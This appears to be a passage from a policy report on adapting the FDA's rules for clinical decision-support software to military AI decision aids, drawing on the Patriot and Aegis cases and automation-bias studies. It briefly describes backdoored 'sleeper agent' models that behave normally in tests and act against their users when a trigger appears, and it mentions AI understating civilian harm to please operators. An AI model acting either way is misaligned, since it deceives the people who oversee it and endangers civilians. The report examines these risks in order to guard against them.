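| Ranked target list | Ordinary procurement, if officers can review it in time | Heightened review, because it analyses sensor data | Only under the full rule |
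| One recommended weapon for a moving target | Heightened review | Heightened review | Yes |
| Air-defence prompt with seconds to veto | Heightened review | Heightened review | Yes, though the review might not prevent accidents |

### Three plans for a river crossing

Suppose a staff has two days to decide whether to cross a river by the bridge, cross by the ford or wait a day, and the software shows the reports behind each plan. The officers have real alternatives and time to examine them, so the short rule requires only ordinary procurement. The full rule also requires only ordinary procurement if the software takes the enemy's positions from analysts' reports, but it requires heightened review if the software itself finds the enemy in drone video.

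Ordinary procurement is a reasonable result if the worry is that officers will accept a plan without thinking, but it is less reassuring given how many people a bad plan could kill. The three plans could also share a mistake, such as assuming that the ford is shallow enough for tanks this week and the bridge will be strong enough for them next week.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI may systematically recommend escalation because it gives too little weight to political consequences. A commander given three aggressive plans can choose how to attack, but may not notice that the list has no restrained option.

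A military rule would give some of the most consequential software the least scrutiny unless it included a power like the Health Secretary's to bring dangerous exempt software back under device rules.

### Twenty launchers on a list

A program that ranks twenty suspected rocket launchers seems to pass the short rule easily if officers have a day to study the list and can see the sources for each entry. But the FDA's ranked lists offer alternatives for one patient. A doctor who sees pneumonia, heart failure and asthma on a list knows that they probably aren't all correct, whereas all twenty launchers could be real, so an officer doesn't have the same reason to doubt any of them.

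The full rule avoids this problem because the program fails Criterion 1. It interprets video and radar, much as some medical software reads scans. Heightened review is the right result for the target list, but that result doesn't depend on the number of options.

Criterion 1 is still a rough guide to danger. It would require heightened review for a program that counts lorries in a friendly supply depot from drone pictures, but not for a targeting program that works only from old records. An outdated record can lead to a school being targeted. Criterion 2 might require heightened review for the targeting program, but only if somebody checked whether its records were still accurate.

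### One weapon for a moving target

Now suppose one of the launchers is about to leave, and the software recommends the only armed aircraft close enough to hit it. In the example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, an officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the software's new estimate of harm to civilians against the risk that the launcher will escape.

Both rules require heightened review, which is appropriate because the three people making the decision probably can't recalculate the estimate in a few minutes, though they can argue about whether the strike is worth the expected harm. Reviewers could test such estimates against the results of earlier strikes before anyone relied on them.

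Adding a second aircraft to the screen wouldn't change the result, because the officers would still have too little time. If the launcher were staying for a week, urgency would no longer be a reason for heightened review, and the software might qualify for a military version of the FDA's exception for cases with only one appropriate option.

### The Patriot shootdowns

An air-defence crew with seconds to veto a launch can't examine the basis for it, so both rules require heightened review. The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (which Cummings misdates to 2004) show how serious the danger is.

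*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of the Patriot air defence system by an Army psychologist who first worked on it in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance against using automatic mode, but it came to trust that mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

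In the first shootdown, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the system in automatic mode.

Later, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at the battalion, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

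A list of options probably wouldn't have helped. The tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten what the order would make the system do, and the FDA's test isn't designed to find that kind of misunderstanding. Heightened review might have found it if testers had tried combining standby launchers with automatic mode. But commanders adopted that combination during the war, after the first shootdown, so a review completed years earlier could easily have missed it.

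The Army also had warnings from a 1992 paper by Hawley on the risks of automated air defence and from tests before 2003 that produced some of the same kinds of incidents. It still reduced crews' training and experience. A military version of the FDA's rule would have put Patriot in the right category, but this would have achieved little unless reviewers could withhold approval until the Army fixed the problems.

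Accounts differ on how much the crews decided for themselves. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack. Hawley describes the F-18 shootdown as an automatic engagement. This difference matters for judging the crews but not for applying the FDA's test, because a crew has only seconds to check whether it is approving an attack or deciding whether to veto one.

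A fixed minimum time might not have helped either. The ten-second veto window that Cummings describes is twice the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, so it would have met that standard even without the exemption for urgent defensive systems.

After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Requiring more human review during an attack can therefore leave troops undefended.

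### Why Aegis was different

The Navy's Aegis system, much like the Army's Patriot, can identify threats and fire automatically. The FDA's test would put both in the same category. But Kahn and colleagues found large differences in how the two services used them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said crew training relied on rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do this automatically. Its training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. Aegis crews therefore had more reason to question the display and more people to do so.

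The Navy's approach did not prevent a much deadlier accident. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of a possible attack.

Patriot crews trusted wrong information, while the Vincennes crew had correct information and didn't use it. A few accidents can't show which service had the safer approach overall. But if reviewers tested only whether crews caught the system's mistakes, they could approve a system even though crews were likely to miss its correct warnings.

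### When a list works like a single recommendation

A supplier could satisfy Criterion 3 with a ranked list and still expect almost everyone to choose the first entry. Experiments give some hints that people concentrate on the top of a list. Officers in a headquarters might also favor the first entry because choosing the second could mean explaining to a superior why they had overruled the software.

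But if the first entry is the best option 95% of the time, good officers should choose it about 95% of the time. A more useful measure is how often they choose it when it is wrong. An army could find out by planting bad first entries in exercises, and if officers rarely noticed them, it could treat the list as a single recommendation. This seems to be the best reply to the objection, although it goes well beyond current medical practice. At the FDA's town hall, Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on which usability tests could show that software allows independent review.

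Developers could also get around the rule by adding options that nobody would sensibly choose. Danzis and Dworkin report that policymakers as well as companies criticised the FDA's 2022 rule for encouraging this. The temptation may be greater in military planning, since generating two more plans with a language model takes almost no effort. Bad extra plans would waste the staff's time, and a tired commander might choose one.

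The Army already requires courses of action to be feasible and significantly different from each other, and reviewers could apply the same standard to software as a partial check for filler. They could also remove the software's ranking and give the plans to experienced officers in a series of exercises. If no officer ever chose the plan the software had ranked third, that plan would probably be filler. This test could wrongly label a plan as filler if it is useful only in rare situations, so the exercises would need to include some unusual ones.

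### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

The FDA's exception for single recommendations reduces the incentive to add filler options, but it creates another opportunity for abuse, because someone has to judge when only one option is appropriate. In medicine, a company can at least point to guidelines, but a company selling targeting software can't know years in advance which weapons will be appropriate in a particular battle.

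The software could make that judgment at the time, and some of it would be straightforward. An aircraft without enough fuel to reach the target is not an option, and an officer can check the fuel. But the software could also rule out a ground team because soldiers might die, or a smaller bomb because it might miss. Those exclusions depend on how much risk the commander is willing to accept. If the screen shows only the remaining weapon, the commander may never learn that there were other options.

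The estimates behind such exclusions could also be biased. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI systems may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians. Such an underestimate could make a large bomb look like the only appropriate weapon.

Holding fire is also almost always an option. If it counts as an appropriate one, the exception will rarely apply to an attack. If it doesn't count, a screen that displays an attack as the only appropriate option could make the attack seem unavoidable.

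The best reply is to limit the exception to cases where the user can check the facts that rule out the alternatives. The software would show what it had excluded and why, and would always include the option to hold fire. The exception would then be almost useless for targeting, since the user would see several options anyway. It could still help with routine work, such as directing a supply convoy to the only road that a flood has left open.

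### Hundreds of approvals in a day

The FDA judges urgency by the decision the software supports, but a long queue can create time pressure even when no single decision is urgent. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American commander Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI can "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". It also reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

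Each person on the smaller team therefore did the work of 100 people on the older one. Much of the saving may have been in collecting and sorting information, so this ratio doesn't show that anyone approved targets carelessly. But if the software produces recommendations much faster and the number of people checking them stays the same, each recommendation will get less attention.

A simple calculation shows when this becomes a problem. If n officers each have T minutes to review N recommendations, the average time for each one is:

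t = nT / N

Suppose two officers each work eight hours, or 960 minutes in total. They have 24 minutes for each suspected launcher if there are 40 to review, but only 2.4 minutes if there are 400. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can review at most 96 in a day, even if every launcher will stay where it is for a week.

Criterion 4 can cover this case because it depends on the time available for review. A military rule could treat a decision as time-critical whenever the time available is shorter than the time a proper check takes. The same software might then pass when a unit reviews 40 targets a day and fail when the unit reviews 400.

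The supplier doesn't control the workload, but an army could approve the software for a maximum number of recommendations per officer per day, and require more staff or a new review above that number. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, which would have a similar effect. Either policy would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

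### An Army device that the FDA has already reviewed

The FDA already regulates one kind of military decision aid, software that helps medics treat wounded soldiers. The Army developed an Android app called APPRAISE-HRI to estimate whether a casualty is at risk of severe bleeding. Lagasse (2024) reports in *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* that it was the first triage system of its kind to receive FDA clearance.

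The consultancy Innolitics has published the clearance letter, dated April 5, 2024, and the Army's summary of its evidence. The app receives heart rate and blood pressure from a portable monitor and updates the casualty's bleeding risk level every minute. Level I means low risk, level II average risk for an injured patient, and level III high risk. The medic uses the level, along with other information, to help decide who needs immediate attention and evacuation.

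APPRAISE-HRI is a Class II device in the category for software that monitors blood circulation and notifies the user at an important decision point. The FDA created that category through the De Novo process for an earlier product, the Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability, and published the classification order in the Federal Register (2022). The Army then showed through the 510(k) process that its app was substantially equivalent. RegDataLab's *510(k) K233249* lists the app under a product name that ends with "For Military Use".

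The clearance documents don't discuss the four exemption criteria, but it is easy to see from the FDA's current guidance why the app wasn't exempt. The app analyses a stream of repeated measurements, so it fails Criterion 1. The FDA gives a similar example of software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect when a patient is getting worse. APPRAISE-HRI also produces a single risk level, which is a specific output under Criterion 3. Medics may have to act on that risk level too quickly to review its basis under Criterion 4.

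The Army's label says that the app "is not intended to diagnose or direct treatment". That sounds much like Criterion 3, but it doesn't make the app exempt. Adding a list of evacuation options wouldn't make it exempt either, because the app would still analyse a pattern of vital signs.

To support the clearance, the Army tested the app on data from 5,895 trauma patients at nine sites. It reported likelihood ratios of 0.18 for level I, 0.70 for level II and 6.88 for level III. Each ratio is the number by which that result multiplies the odds that a patient is bleeding severely. If 10% of casualties were bleeding severely, a level III result would raise a casualty's probability to about 43%, and a level I result would lower it to about 2%. A medic who treated level III as proof of severe bleeding would therefore often be wrong.

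Class II devices of this type must also have a usability assessment. In the Army's study, medics interpreted the risk levels correctly and said the app was easy to use. This is evidence that they understood the display, but it doesn't show how often they would follow a wrong risk level when other signs contradicted it. The review therefore left the question of automation bias mostly open, even though it was fairly thorough.

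In *New FDA guidance on artificial intelligence will help MRDC field better drugs*, Lagasse (2025) quotes Valeria Sena-Weltin, an Army regulatory scientist, as saying that "the more power you give to an AI model for decision making", the more documentation its developer needs to show that it is safe. This broader principle is closer to the reason for reviewing APPRAISE-HRI than the number of options on its screen.

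The FDA received the Army's application on September 28, 2023, and cleared the app a little over six months later, so a civilian agency can review urgent military software within months, before it is used. But the research behind the application took more than two decades and relied on patients whose hospital records showed whether they had been bleeding. It may be much harder to find out which of a targeting system's recommendations were right, especially after a strike has destroyed the evidence.

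## What would a military rule need beyond the FDA test?

The FDA's distinction between lists and single recommendations matters in practice because an outside agency can demand evidence from a company before it sells its product. An army that copied the distinction without such a reviewer would only be labeling software. It would also be borrowing a rule from hospitals, where the conditions and users are different.

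### Who could demand the evidence?

In the United States, the strongest candidate is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Its director reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

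The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the director to approve the operational test plan for a major weapon program in writing, and it generally bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the test. The Pentagon can't decide on full production until Congress has received the director's opinion on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon is suitable for combat. But the Pentagon can go ahead even if that opinion is unfavourable, and it can send a weapon to troops before the director's report is ready. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to clear a device.

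This law fits software badly. Full production is a natural checkpoint for a missile, but a company can copy a planning program to every headquarters as soon as the first copy works. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, explains that programs on the software acquisition pathway don't count as major defense programs, however much they cost. In 2025 the Pentagon required that pathway for software development, according to JD Supra's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*. A stand-alone decision aid can therefore probably reach troops without the independent report that a major weapon needs.

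The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) goes further. It covers operational testing of AI systems on every standard acquisition pathway. Testers must withhold some test data from developers, so that a system can't do well just because its developers had the answers. They must also evaluate whether users can interpret the system's decisions. But the manual excludes generative AI, including the language models that now draft military plans, until the procedures for testing it mature.

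The test office would struggle to take on much more work at its present size. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services could use a rapid acquisition route to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route, according to GAO figures quoted in the letter to Hegseth.

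Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons deliveries, and that shrinking it would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is possible, since the armed services still do their own testing. But the Patriot case shows that a second opinion can matter, because the Army cut crews' training despite warnings from tests.

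Another candidate is the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office both promotes AI and oversees its responsible use. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the Pentagon considers these aims compatible because officers will adopt software sooner if they trust it. But an office meant to spread AI quickly has a reason not to fail a program. The office is also understaffed. By February 2026, it had filled only three of the ten positions for overseeing responsible AI, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

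A civilian agency outside the Pentagon would be more independent than either office, but it would have to recruit people with security clearances and knowledge of combat. The test office therefore looks like the better choice, provided Congress extends its authority to stand-alone software, lets it withhold approval, and pays for more staff.

A serious objection to any such review is that it may be too slow, because an enemy can change tactics in a week and troops may need an update just as quickly. The reviewer could approve certain kinds of update in advance. A commander could also use unreviewed software in an emergency if the reviewer examined it soon afterwards, much as the law already allows for major weapons. This emergency permission should expire after a few months, because otherwise commanders might treat every program as an emergency.

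### Missing feedback, secrets and enemies

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic usually finds out within days whether the patient is getting better. This feedback is imperfect because some patients recover despite the wrong drug, and nobody sees what the other three drugs would have done. But hospitals treat thousands of similar infections, so researchers can compare the results. A military staff may plan only one river crossing in a whole war, which would leave researchers with far fewer similar cases to compare.

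Feedback from strikes can also be lopsided. An army may learn that an officer wrongly spared a rocket launcher when the launcher later fires, but if the officer wrongly strikes a lorry, the army may record the wreck as a launcher. Software that learned from such records could appear more accurate than it was and recommend attacks too readily. Exercises provide better evidence because the organisers know which vehicles are launchers.

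Secrecy makes independent review harder. Criterion 4 depends on a doctor being able to look at the studies behind a recommendation, but an officer may not have clearance to learn how an intelligence agency obtained an intercepted message. A specialist with clearance could check the source and rate its reliability, but the officer would then be relying on the specialist, which isn't quite independent review. Medical companies also protect their algorithms, and hospitals protect patients' records, but much of the evidence for treatments is public.

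Secrecy also affects the reviewers. GAO found that the test office had lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security. Some test results should stay secret. But while anyone can read the Army's summary of the evidence for its bleeding-risk app, the public has no comparable way to check whether a targeting program works.

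War also differs from medicine because the enemy wants the software to be wrong. Hospitals face hackers and a few patients who invent symptoms to get drugs, but most patients want an accurate diagnosis. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could feed a military program false sensor data or corrupt the data used to train it. Listing more options doesn't protect against this if they all rely on the same false radar track.

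The Pentagon's manual requires tests against such attacks. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has tampered with to behave normally in tests and work against their users when a particular trigger appears. Even a demanding test before use could miss such tampering. A military rule would therefore need continued monitoring, and a quick way to return to an earlier version of the software, which the manual also calls for.

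### Are future officers harder to mislead?

Most experiments on automation bias have tested civilians. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Every participant judged whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. They had either ten or seven seconds, and the researchers hid some of these features to make the task harder. After a first answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. For each aircraft, the researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would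 be right.

The table covers AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where people could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, out of all answers with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, out of all answers with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

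The second row is the most useful, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. The researchers adjusted those figures for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and scores in a practice round. The gap between cadets and the public is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers interpret the last row as evidence that people often reject good advice. But the count evidently includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the advice, so it doesn't show whether cadets were too suspicious of AI.

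The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for part of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

It isn't clear that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but a stronger background in AI did not significantly predict who resisted wrong advice. Also, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that officers will behave like online volunteers. It doesn't show whether officers would do better with lists of options, because each aircraft had only two possible identities and nobody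 saw a list.

### Sorting by consequence and influence

The international risk categories behind the FDA's 2019 draft suggest another way to decide which software needs review. Category IV carries the most risk.

| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

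Software informs care if its information won't trigger any action soon, and drives care if it helps guide the next test or treatment. It treats or diagnoses if people will act on its output almost immediately. Telling a doctor the treatment options was one example of informing care, and it resembles the lists that the FDA later preferred. But unlike the present distinction between lists and directives, the categories also depended on how much harm a mistake could do.

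A military version could replace the patient's condition with the likely harm from a bad decision. Software for planning a river crossing would then face heightened review even if it lists three plans, because a mistake could kill hundreds of people. Software that suggests one route for a routine supply convoy might not need that review.

No experiment in this literature shows that such tiers make users more careful. They are meant to direct reviewers' time to the most dangerous software, which matters for a test office with 45 civilian posts. Judging how much a program influences decisions is the hard part. A supplier would have an incentive to claim that its program only informs officers, and that could be true in one headquarters but false in another where everyone takes the top suggestion.

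### Testing people with wrong advice

A reviewer could measure that influence by planting wrong advice in exercises and counting how often officers follow it. The officers would also need to get correct advice and make some decisions without any, so that the reviewer could tell whether the software helped them overall.

The West Point experiment shows that this is practical, at least for simple decisions. The Pentagon's manual already tells testers to check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but it sets no limit on how often users may follow bad advice.

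A limit would need a fairly large test. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that officers follow wrong advice less than 10% of the time. If they reject every one of n planted errors, n must be large enough that:

(1 − 0.10)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the army would need at least 29 planted errors without a single failure. For a limit of 1%, it would need 299. The calculation treats the decisions as independent, so 29 good decisions by one alert officer wouldn't be enough. West Point's cadets had an estimated failure rate of 8.3%, but the 95% confidence interval ran up to 12.1%, so they would not have met even the 10% limit with confidence.

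Planted errors should also be rare, because a test full of mistakes would make officers more watchful and the software look safer than it is. About half the advice in the West Point experiment was wrong, far more than anyone would accept from software in service. In their paper on the cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

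But if only one suggestion in 50 is wrong, officers must make 1,450 decisions to encounter 29 planted errors. That may be practical for identifying vehicles in photographs, but not for operations that take a staff two days to plan. For those, reviewers would have to settle for a few realistic exercises and a less certain answer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An army could also change the display so that people do more of the thinking, for example by removing the ranking, as the Tomahawk's designers planned to do. There is little evidence that this works. An unranked display seems best suited to choices such as the river crossing, where the answer depends on how much risk the commander will accept. It would work poorly for twenty incoming missiles, because the crew needs to know at once which will arrive first.

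Alternatively, the software could hold back its advice until the officer has recorded a judgment. The staff would write down which crossing they favoured and why before seeing a comparison of the three plans. If they later changed their minds, investigators could see how much the software had influenced them.

Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped. The physicians in the skin disease experiment also answered first, but they still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers after seeing wrong advice. Answering first could also make people stick to a bad answer when the software is right.

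This method takes time, and a tired officer could type in anything to get to the advice. A unit with 400 suspected launchers to review couldn't use it for all of them, but it could ask for the officer's judgment first on a random one in twenty. The army could use those 20 cases to check regularly how well its officers do without help, and the officers would get some practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that people who repeatedly defer to AI will lose the ability to make these assessments themselves.

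### Showing when the software is less reliable

Software could also show users when to doubt its output. A program trained to recognise launchers in deserts might display a warning when it snows, and a planning program could show that its report on the ford is two weeks old. Officers could then focus their checks where mistakes were most likely.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. That is partly fair, because testing ought to matter, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The result shows that a label can change what military users do, and that a misleading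 one could do harm.

A useful label has to be calibrated. If a program marks each object in a group as 80% likely to be a launcher, about 80% of them should turn out to be launchers. To check this, the army needs to know what the objects were, and it often won't. An enemy's decoys could also lead the program to assign high probabilities to objects that aren't launchers.

Detecting that conditions have changed is easier. The Pentagon's manual calls for timely detection of "data drift", a change in the data that a system receives. Software can detect that today's images differ from the ones it was trained on, even if nobody knows whether its answers are right. The main drawback, apart from having to build and monitor the display, is false alarms, because officers will soon ignore a warning that appears every time a cloud passes.

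### A named person and a review of every target

Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on the people and purchasing rules around the software. Whenever AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, they want the chain of command to name a specific person accountable for the engagement. That person would have a strong reason to check the software's work. But the memo offers no evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, and the rule could just give the army someone to blame. It would be fair only if the accountable person could demand more time or refuse to attack.

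The proposal that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage would catch mistakes that spot checks miss, but it would take a lot of staff time. If a proper review takes ten minutes at each of three stages, 400 targets need 200 hours of work, or 25 officers working eight hours each. That much work may well be justified when the alternative is bombing a school. An army without enough officers to do it should approve fewer targets, though a commander under attack may not have that choice.

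The memo also calls for standards that software must meet before the Pentagon buys it. Programs would have to resist manipulation and reliably follow the intent of their commanders and operators. Suppliers might also have to provide a readable and faithful account of the software's reasoning and declare which parts of it they can't interpret. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), more modestly recommends that contracts require suppliers to say which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety concerns, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI".

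That kind of disclosure should be fairly easy, since the supplier already knows what it built. A faithful account of a language model's reasoning is much harder to guarantee, but the standard would still be useful if it required suppliers to admit this difficulty.

### Combining these measures with the FDA's distinction

An army could first sort software by how much harm it could cause and require heightened review for anything that could cause grave harm, whatever form its output took. It could use the FDA's distinction for less dangerous software, with an exception for single directives when the stakes were very low.

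The other measures would work differently depending on the output.

| Measure | With an option list | With a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong advice | Tests whether officers just take the top entry | Tests whether officers reject it when it is wrong |
| No ranking | Goes further than the FDA, which allows ranked lists | Does not apply |
| Judgment before advice | Lets officers notice if their own choice is missing from the list | Gives officers an alternative, namely their own choice |
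| Reliability display | Can mark the doubtful entries | Can warn officers to look for alternatives |
| Named accountable person | Must answer for the choice among the options | Must answer for accepting the recommendation |

A rule could sometimes require officers to record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation, instead of requiring the software to list options. An officer who has chosen one aircraft for a strike and then sees the software recommend another has two real options to compare. This would avoid the artificial choices that companies complained about in medicine, but the approach depends on the officer making a serious attempt at the first choice.

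A staff with two days to plan a river crossing could use all of these measures. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to stop a launch can't record a judgment or compare options, and would barely have time to read a warning. That crew must take the wrong-advice tests and complete the training before the battle, and the reviewer must be able to keep the system out of automatic mode until the crew has passed the tests.
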